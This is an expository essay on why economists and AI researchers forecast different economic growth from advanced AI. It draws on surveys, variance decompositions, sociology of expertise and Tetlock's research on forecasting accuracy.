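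- Are firms taking up AI at the pace of electricity, or much faster? Economists' knowledge of past technologies is worth less if the pace is very different.
- Do AI researchers with no stake in an AI company expect less growth than equally well-informed colleagues who have one? A large gap would strengthen the argument from financial interest.
- Do people with proven forecasting records beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects? If they don't, the case for trusting neither camp loses most of its practical value.

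## Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, the economist who collected the fourteen published forecasts, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree because they have different expectations of what AI will be able to do. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in a sentence quoted by Karger and colleagues. If he is right, the two camps would forecast similar growth once they agreed on AI's future capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this with a survey and concluded the opposite, that experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

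### What the published forecasts show

The assumptions behind the forecasts support Cunningham. Goldman Sachs left out outdoor and physical jobs, and assumed that AI could do tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which is the usual reason for expecting bottlenecks. Growth still takes off because machines learn to do every task within 20 years. In their business-as-usual version of the model, the difficulty of tasks has no upper limit, so some always remain for people.

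In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the gap largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) when most economists do not.

But an economist who estimates the effect of today's AI has not said what would happen if machines could do everything. People who have answered that question, such as Clancy and Besiroglu, can still disagree sharply. To find out how common such disagreement is, someone has to ask a large group of people what would happen if AI had the same specified capabilities.

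### Forecasts that assume the same AI

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar institutions. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

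Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would fit best. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The table gives part of each description and each group's average probability.

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
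|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Can help in any home or factory | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

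The economists and the AI experts gave almost the same answers, which counts against the idea that the two fields expect different machines, at least by 2030. Respondents then forecast average US growth for two five-year periods, first overall and then on the assumption of each scenario. These are the medians:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
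|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts disagree more about growth when both assume rapid AI progress. If the dispute were only about AI, sharing that assumption should bring their forecasts closer together. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median growth forecast is half a point above the economists' overall, but 1.8 points above it when both assume rapid progress.

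Neither figure is close to explosive growth. The economists' extra percentage point would make the US economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than their overall forecast does. That is a large gain, but the country has grown that fast before. Karger and colleagues report that economists often pointed out in their written explanations that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

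Slow adoption explains only part of the difference between the two fields. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and with 62 percent in 2050, close to the AI experts' 60 percent. The two groups therefore expect similar use of AI by 2050 but still disagree on how much growth it will bring.

### Splitting the disagreement into parts

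Medians don't show how much people within a group disagree, or what they disagree about. Karger and colleagues therefore split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, here called Ann and Ben.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
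| Ben | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Ann's overall forecast is 1.6 points higher than Ben's. If Ben kept his own growth figures but adopted Ann's 40 percent, his forecast would rise to 3.8 percent. About two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from their disagreement about AI.

Ann and Ben are also each unsure which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in each one, so the variance has four parts. The table compares these parts with the same parts of the variance in the real respondents' growth forecasts.

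| Source of variance | Ann and Ben | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| A person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
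| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Ann and Ben disagree more about AI than about growth within a scenario, but the economists show the opposite pattern. In their forecasts for 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1 percent of the total, and disagreement about AI for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues discuss the economists in most detail, but an appendix gives similar figures for the AI experts, 14.3 and 0.5 percent. Combining the two groups, which also captures disagreement between the fields, gives 15.5 and 0.4 percent.

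The 0.3 percent doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. In this method, though, disagreement about scenarios matters only as far as the scenarios differ in growth:

disagreement about scenarios = variance of the probabilities × (growth gap between scenarios)²

The growth gap is more than five points for Ann and Ben, but the published variances imply that it is only about one point for the economists. If the economists' gap were about seven points and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI would contribute as much variance as disagreement about growth within scenarios.

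The variance result therefore follows largely from the growth forecasts themselves. Most respondents don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much, so how likely they think it is hardly affects their forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others. Cunningham's explanation could still be right for people who expect AGI to make growth explode, because a small change in the probability they give AGI changes their growth forecast a great deal.

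### Weaknesses in the test

Karger and colleagues count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Their calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of the two will happen appear to agree about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent. But the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so correcting the error would shift only roughly one or two percent of the variance from economics to AI.

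The 2030 cutoff is a more serious problem. The first growth period ends in 2029, before AI has to reach the abilities in the scenario. The second starts fifteen years later, and the scenarios don't describe AI in between. Two people could both expect slow progress to 2030, while one thinks machines will overtake people in 2040 and the other thinks they never will. Their growth forecasts for 2050 could be far apart, and the method would attribute the whole difference to economics. This may be one reason the AI experts' disagreement within scenarios is twice as large for 2050 as for 2030.

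Much of the disagreement within scenarios doesn't concern very capable AI. In the economists' forecasts for 2030, the rapid scenario accounts for 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points, and the other two scenarios for 10.5. Some of that 10.5 must come from ordinary differences over population, trade or politics. The rapid scenario still contributes far more than its 14 percent probability would suggest, so economists do disagree more about growth when AI is very capable.

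Each scenario also combines several abilities, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could imagine different machines from the same description. They think this had a limited effect on disagreement, because respondents who departed from the text usually did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. But if many respondents imagined weaker robots, they would all have given lower growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, since most models of explosive growth need machines that can do physical work.

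The method is poorly suited to studying explosive growth because Karger and colleagues counted any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. A respondent who expected 30 percent growth therefore looks the same as one who expected 10. The cap shrinks both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within the rapid one, so it could bias the comparison either way.

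They also dropped respondents whose answers were inconsistent, which removed 22 percent of the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2030 and 7 percent of the economists'. Respondents fail this check most easily when they think rapid AI progress is likely, expect it to change growth a lot, and still give a narrow range for growth overall. The check may therefore have removed some of the people whose growth forecasts depend most on AI progress.

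The sample is another weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 percent) completed the survey. Some of those did not meet the criteria for their group, which left 121. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference. The survey also displayed past growth figures prominently, which Karger and colleagues say may have kept the forecasts too close to history.

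### Cunningham's objection to the growth forecasts

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay written partly in response to the survey, Cunningham (2026) argues that the forecasts for rapid progress don't fit standard economic models. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical work through robots, and considers the rapid scenario close to this.

His calculation starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of H100-equivalent chips he expects in 2030, and doubles the number every year. He assumes they are all in the United States and estimates that output would at first rise by a third each year, then soon double every year as investment followed. His first estimate is too high. The 167 million or so human workers would not double, so with labour's weight at two-thirds, growth in the first year would be nearer 24 percent. Either rate would be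 several times what the economists forecast.

Cunningham also answers the argument about slow adoption. Suppose potential output doubles every year, and the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year. Closing half of a fixed gap would then take about 20 years. Actual output would grow by 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 56 percent in the fifth. Growth would first pass 30 percent in the fourth year, so even a long lag delays explosive growth in this example by only about three years.

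Some people told Cunningham that they gave moderate forecasts because AGI could either raise or destroy output. He replies that they should then have given much wider ranges. In the survey, the economists' 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s is 0.4 percent overall and 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario, so bad outcomes look slightly less likely in the rapid scenario. Cunningham's reply is fair, although a 10th percentile would not show a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

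His calculation assumes that every AI worker can fully replace a human one. Physical work such as repairing a roof requires robots, and the rapid scenario doesn't say how many there would be. The scenario also covers most tasks, while his definition covers all of them. That difference alone can't explain the economists' 3.5 percent. Even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, output would rise sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.3, which is equivalent to growth of 10 percent a year for twenty years.

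The sevenfold figure applies only if the automated tasks become almost free, but the rapid scenario requires AI to be just as cheap as a person, and a machine that costs as much as the worker it replaces saves nothing. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an AI worker that costs $40,000 would make growth explosive only if the economy saved about 40 percent of its output, even if the machines never wore out. An economist who assumed AI would cost as much as a person could reasonably forecast 3.5 percent, but one who expected its price to keep halving every two or three years would need some other reason for the delay to make the same forecast.

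The cost of AI is therefore a likely source of the disagreement. Estimating it takes both engineers, who know more about what a robot will cost to build, and economists, who know more about how rising demand would affect the prices of chips, energy and land. Cunningham no longer presents the dispute as purely about AI. He grants that some people he respects seem to expect AGI without an upheaval, and he isn't sure how much of this comes from different definitions.

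### Differences between fields and within them

The February 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, included a shorter version of the same questions. LEAP treats computer scientists as a separate group, and nearly half of its economists were at the world's top fifty economics institutions when the panel began. Karger and colleagues report the median answers of 54 economists, 51 computer scientists and 126 AI experts from industry and policy.

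| | Economists | Computer scientists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Growth 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth 2045–49, overall | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

The economists and computer scientists barely differ in what they expect overall, and where they do differ, it is in the opposite direction from what Cunningham's explanation predicts. The economists think rapid AI progress is slightly more likely, while the computer scientists expect more growth from it. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the computer scientists expect growth of 9.3 percent or more in 2025–29, compared with 4.8 percent or more for a quarter of the economists.

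The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but both forecast growth of 2.5 percent up to 2029. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI while keeping the same growth forecast. Similar growth forecasts are also unsurprising, because if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, making it 10 percentage points more likely raises the average forecast by only a tenth of a point.

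Experts and superforecasters have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from summer 2025. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

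In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees even odds of it happening by 2050 and a one-in-four chance by 2039. These answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and LEAP's experts had forecast growth of 3 percent for around that time. Many experts therefore take AGI seriously without expecting explosive growth to follow quickly. However, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more narrowly than Cunningham does, as a system that does no physical work and can cost up to five times as much as a person.

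The median expert expected AI to succeed 80 percent of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts predicted that AI would reach 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. During the survey, with more than seven months of that year left, the research organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Typical economists and AI experts disagree much less than the best-known people in their fields. The median economist expects TFP growth to rise from about 1 percent a year now to 1.5 percent in the late 2040s. Even if AI causes only part of that rise, its contribution is probably well above Acemoglu's 0.07 points, though over a longer period. The median AI expert expects overall growth of 3 percent by the late 2040s, far below the 10 to 15 percent that Dario Amodei has suggested.

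High forecasts are nonetheless more common among AI experts. In Karger and colleagues' main survey, if AI progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect growth of at least 10 percent in the late 2040s, and a quarter see at least a one-in-ten chance of about 16 percent or more. The top quarter of economists expect at least 4.5 percent. Forecasters of explosive growth thus seem to be a substantial minority of the AI field, with most of their colleagues closer to the economists and superforecasters. The survey included too few well-known economists, only two of 69, to show whether they are more sceptical than others.

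## How each field decides who counts as an expert

Karger and colleagues compared economists with AI experts, and nearly half of the people they accepted as AI experts worked on policy. A different rule for choosing experts might have changed the result, since LEAP's computer scientists expected rapid AI progress to bring faster growth up to 2029 than its AI experts from industry and policy did.

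Less formally, economists and AI researchers also decide who counts as an expert whenever they call a forecast unserious or tell the other field to stick to its own subject. Sociologists have studied how scientists do this and what they gain by it.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked instead how scientists draw the line in practice. He used the term boundary-work for their efforts to win authority or resources by describing science in a way that leaves a rival outside it. He distinguished three aims:

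- Expansion: a profession claims a subject that another profession already handles, and plays up the contrast between them.
- Expulsion, which Gieryn calls monopolization: members push out rivals who claim to belong, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur".
- Protection of autonomy: members resist outside control by blaming other people for the consequences of their work.

His example of the third is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The government wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. The panel replied that university research was far removed from weapons technology. But when it discussed funding, it stressed how much technology depended on university research.

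Gieryn's account of phrenology gives the clearest example of expulsion. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies said that he had religious and political motives and that his theory was too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's claim that one part of the brain was larger in men than in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe said that the experts had already made up their minds, compared himself with Galileo and told the public to judge for themselves. He failed to get a chair at the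 university or to set up a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

The anatomists had a lot to gain from Combe's defeat. Phrenology threatened their reputations and the way the university divided up its subjects, and its claims about religion could have turned churchmen against science in general. These interests help explain why the anatomists fought so hard, but have no bearing on whether they were right. They were right, because bumps on the skull don't reveal character. Yet psychologists later adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, which shows that a discredited group can still have a few good ones.

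Boundary-work may also explain why economists ignored a forecast of 30 percent growth, or why AI researchers ignored a forecast of 2 percent, but we still have to look at the models and the evidence to find out which forecast is better.

Scientists may also change their standards to suit the opponent. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public funding of science, called science practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but theoretical and above mere usefulness when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, since science is all of these things. But Tyndall's example suggests checking whether each camp holds itself to the standard it demands of the other.

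Tyndall also lost a contest with engineers over who should advise the government. From 1866 he was a scientific adviser on lighting Britain's lighthouses, which had traditionally been the engineers' job. He wanted more basic research, while the engineers were content with what they knew. He resigned in protest in 1882. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing in this way for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. Nobody has clear jurisdiction over AI's effect on growth. Economists can claim it because growth is their subject, and AI researchers because AI is the proposed cause. Gieryn and Abbott were writing about other disputes, so how well their ideas fit this one is a matter of interpretation.

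### The rules for being an economist

Economists pay less attention to neighbouring fields than other social scientists do. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) reports that 81 percent of citations in leading economics journals in 1997 were to other work in economics. The equivalent figures for political science, anthropology and sociology were between 52 and 59 percent. The paper also counts citations in each field's flagship American journal from 2000 to 2009, and the table shows what share of them went to the top 25 journals in each field.

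| Citing journal | To economics | To political science | To sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

Over ten years, the economists' journal cited the leading sociology journals about 90 times out of nearly 30,000 citations, while the sociologists' journal cited economics about 550 times out of 24,000. Sociologists' greater use of books, which the count leaves out, may explain some of the difference.

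A 2006 survey of American professors also supports this. In it, 57 percent of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 28 percent of political scientists, 25 percent of sociologists and 9 percent of psychologists. Only about 44 economists replied, but the gap is large.

These figures are old, and they compare economics only with other social sciences and a few related fields. Fourcade and colleagues did not include computer scientists, so the figures don't show that economists are more insular than they are. Still, the figures make it plausible that an argument from outside economics would have trouble getting economists' attention.

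Economists also judge expertise by the form of an argument. One eminent economist told Fourcade, "If you don't follow certain rules, you are not an economist." For decades after the Second World War, the main rule was to reduce an argument to a small set of equations. Since the 1990s, economists have put more weight on showing cause and effect with data, ideally from a randomised trial.

A forecast of growth after full automation can meet the older standard but not the newer one, because no fully automated economy exists to supply the data. An economist can fairly ask for a formal model before taking explosive growth seriously, since a model makes hidden assumptions explicit. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, for instance, shows how much their result depends on saving. But economists such as Korinek have already published such models. The request becomes boundary-work if the economist keeps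 making it without reading them, or never asks for a model from someone who assumes that 2 percent growth will continue.

### "Science fiction"

Rinehart called explosive growth "science fiction" in the title of a 2024 article. He was responding to the journalist Tim Lee, who had publicly wished that more economists would join discussions of superintelligence. Rinehart gives the idea an economic answer, even though the label suggests it doesn't deserve one. He applies the label only to the growth forecast. He expects to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime, and he thinks that merely doubling productivity would be groundbreaking.

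His main reason is that explosive growth "requires frictionless adoption of all AI systems". Data centres would have to get permits immediately, and businesses would have to switch to new methods at once. This claim is too strong. Permits and reorganisation do take time, but in the GATE simulations and in Cunningham's example, frictions delayed explosive growth and did not prevent it.

Rinehart also argues that explosive growth "breaks the models", because some of them end with infinite income. Such models must fail before that point, but they could still be right about the years when growth first passes 20 percent. Readers can check arguments like these, but those who read only the title learn just that the idea is disreputable.

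### How AI researchers draw the line

Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that economists were "dropping the ball on AI in a very important way". He offered several explanations:

- They refuse to consider the hypothetical case in which AI can replace most workers.
- They treat today's language models as the finished product.
- They have so often been right to doubt that a new technology would transform the economy that they now have "too strong of an immune system" against such claims.
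- They treat the past half-century of steady growth almost as a physical law.
- They prefer to predict the direction of an effect rather than its size.

His interviewer added that economists might fear for their reputations, since a failed forecast of explosive growth would be embarrassing. Besiroglu agreed.

Some of these claims about why economists ignore an idea fit what Fourcade and colleagues found. But even if all the claims were true, explosive growth could still be unlikely. Besiroglu himself estimates that economists' scepticism about new technologies is right 99.9 percent of the time.

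He also said that economists should defer to AI researchers about what AI will be able to do. That is reasonable if AI researchers also defer to economists about how quickly firms adopt new tools and what stays scarce when machines become cheap. Besiroglu works on both subjects and doesn't leave the second to economists. He and Erdil judged for themselves how likely regulation, land and consumers' preferences were to prevent explosive growth.

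His first explanation looks weaker now. When he gave it, he said that building a very powerful system such as GPT-5 might be one of the only ways to make economists take the hypothetical seriously. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The economists Karger and colleagues began surveying that October did consider a world with very capable AI, and they did not expect explosive growth in it. The "immune system" explanation could still apply to them, since they might accept the technology and discount its effects out of habit, but they might also have good reasons for discounting them.

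By his Stanford talk that month, Besiroglu was asking what evidence would change economists' minds. Alma Mater reports that he suggested carefully designed, transparent experiments, and asked whether economists would be persuaded by AI that could do complex office work cheaply in realistic simulations. Such an experiment would help more than asking for deference, because both fields could agree in advance on what counts as success.

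Erdil and Acemoglu have an ordinary disagreement about technology, although Erdil's accusation of "naive extrapolation" sounds like an attempt to exclude Acemoglu from serious forecasting. Erdil calls Acemoglu's estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better", meaning improved versions of today's large language models. He objects to the assumption that AI will still be like that in ten years.

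Erdil contrasts economists' extrapolation with AI researchers' reasoning from first principles. Gieryn compares boundary-work to the use of a foil in fiction, where readers understand Sherlock Holmes better because Watson is beside him. Economists are the foil in Erdil's contrast, which is less sharp than it looks. Kurzweil, Erdil's best-known example of first-principles reasoning, was also extrapolating when he reached the date of 2029 by combining an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the trend of steady improvement in computer chips.

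### People who can talk to both fields

Decisions about AI have to be made before everyone knows whose forecasts were right. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) point out that politicians usually have to choose their experts before the scientists agree. They therefore tried to define expertise by what people know from experience, whatever their qualifications. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with its specialists but not to do their work.

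Collins and Evans's main example is a dispute between scientists and sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where the sheep grazed. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep behaved and where rainwater ran. The scientists knew about radiation and were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Collins and Evans argue that each group had contributory expertise the other lacked. Only one group had to learn to talk to the other, and whichever group could do so was responsible for combining their knowledge. If the scientists would not learn, the farmers needed a go-between who could put their case in scientific terms.

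A forecast of AI's effect on growth needs a similar combination. Jones can contribute to growth theory, and engineers who train AI systems can contribute to AI. Nobody has experience of a fully automated economy, so nobody has contributory expertise in the whole question. But the two fields could still produce a joint forecast if enough economists learned to talk to engineers, or vice versa.

Collins and Evans also argue that scientists speaking outside their own specialism have no more authority than any other citizen. By that standard, Hinton had no special authority on how many radiologists hospitals would employ, and Acemoglu has none on when artificial general intelligence will arrive unless he has learned enough from the people who build AI.

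Some economists have gone to where those people are. Jones gave a lecture in Berkeley in a series on the risks of AI, and an attendee reported that the audience included hardly any economists with doctorates. His later move to Anthropic should improve his interactional expertise, and he can explain to the company why bottlenecks matter. Anthropic also gains a leading growth theorist's authority, which is useful to a company that makes claims about the economy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this exchange of knowledge or the added authority matters more. One sign would be whether AI companies' economists publish results that their employers dislike.

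In 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which organises much of American academic economics, also held a workshop on transformative AI. Young economists can work on explosive growth with less risk to their careers once the profession's institutions treat it as a proper topic. In Abbott's terms, the workshop also strengthened economists' claim to jurisdiction over the subject. When economists run the discussion, they are likely to judge the answers by their own rules, which favour formal models.

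### Distance and certainty

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. People who worked closely on the question knew the weak points in the evidence and had some doubts. Those who relied on the missiles without producing the evidence were more certain. The greatest doubts came from people who favoured a rival weapon, such as Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964 who supported bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group sits in a trough.

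Collins and Evans describe a similar effect, which sociologists call "distance lends enchantment". Scientists in the middle of a controversy hear every counter-argument, while their colleagues in other fields learn about it from summaries that leave out most of the doubts.

Growth forecasts also lose their warnings when people quote only the headline figures. Erdil doesn't treat GATE's 30 percent as a prediction for the next ten years, and Jones and Tonetti pointed out the "weak link" in their own results. Later accounts differ on what Davidson's 30 percent probability of explosive growth refers to.

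The pattern has exceptions. Besiroglu builds growth models, yet he gives explosive growth a three-in-four chance if AI can replace most workers. Closeness also depends on the question. An engineer at an AI company works close to the technology but far from the data on how firms adopt it, and most growth economists are in the opposite position. If MacKenzie's pattern holds here, each group will tend to be too confident about the half of the problem it knows second-hand, at least when that half supports its conclusion.

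### A critique from outside both fields

Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars of government, think neither technical field should have so much authority. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide participants in the debate over advanced AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that three questions separate the camps: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. In their view, science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, so technical knowledge does not settle the debate.

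Fisher and Severini trace the transformationalists' confidence to a long tradition of belief in accelerating progress. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that a technological singularity was certain even though nobody could yet say how it would happen. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines whatever the risks. Fisher and Severini think this last prediction can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that believe such AI is inevitable will race to build it first.

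They also question the surveys that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In one, 31 percent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer. The same doubt applies to Karger and colleagues' survey, which had a far lower response rate.

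The history is a good reason to distrust anyone who treats explosive growth as certain. It is a weaker objection to the growth models, which don't rely on a law of accelerating progress. Trammell and Korinek derive faster growth from machines that can build more machines. Fisher and Severini also cite the finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, whereas they say transformationalists would expect it to double. But semi-endogenous growth models assume that ideas get harder to find, and they still predict explosive growth if AI can do all the work. Evidence can also help answer Fisher and Severini's third question. Economists have estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, and growth statistics will eventually show whether progress has sped up.

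Fisher and Severini want political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history, science and technology, to have a larger part in the debate. This is expansion in Gieryn's sense, because it would give more authority to their own and neighbouring fields. They accept that academics share the blame for the present state of the debate, because many have dismissed questions about the long-run future of technology, especially when they came from the technology industry. AI researchers once dismissed such questions too. Fisher and Severini cite a 2007 observation that most AI researchers, in universities and in industry, were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism.

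They treat the sceptics with similar suspicion. Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, argues that almost all growth follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

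## How domain experts compare with outsiders as forecasters

Modis's forecast for internet use was almost twenty percentage points too low, but one bad forecast is weak evidence against experts as a group. Psychologists have scored tens of thousands of forecasts by specialists and outsiders, mostly about politics and disease. Specialists usually forecast better than the public, but it is doubtful whether they forecast better than practised amateurs, and they often do worse than simple statistical rules.

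### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster says that rain is 70 percent likely and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

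Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain of rain.

Forecasters need both calibration and discrimination to get a low score. They are well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

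### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from academics, intelligence analysts, journalists and other professionals, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the totals as 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions.

A typical question offered three outcomes. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. Most of the experts had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their field for 12 years. Tetlock compared them with several alternatives:

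| Alternative | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Giving each outcome a one-third chance | Slightly better |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Predicting that the recent trend will continue | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

People often quote the first row as proof that experts are useless and leave out the second.

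Thinking style explained which experts forecast best, while politics, qualifications and experience did not. "What experts think matters far less than how they think," Tetlock wrote in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. Both camps in the growth debate can include hedgehogs, since a person can apply either the 2 percent trend or the feedback between machines and output to every question.

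But foxes did worse than hedgehogs at one exercise. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes, because each detailed scenario seemed plausible on its own. A forecaster who imagines many separate routes to explosive growth, or obstacles to it, could easily make the same mistake.

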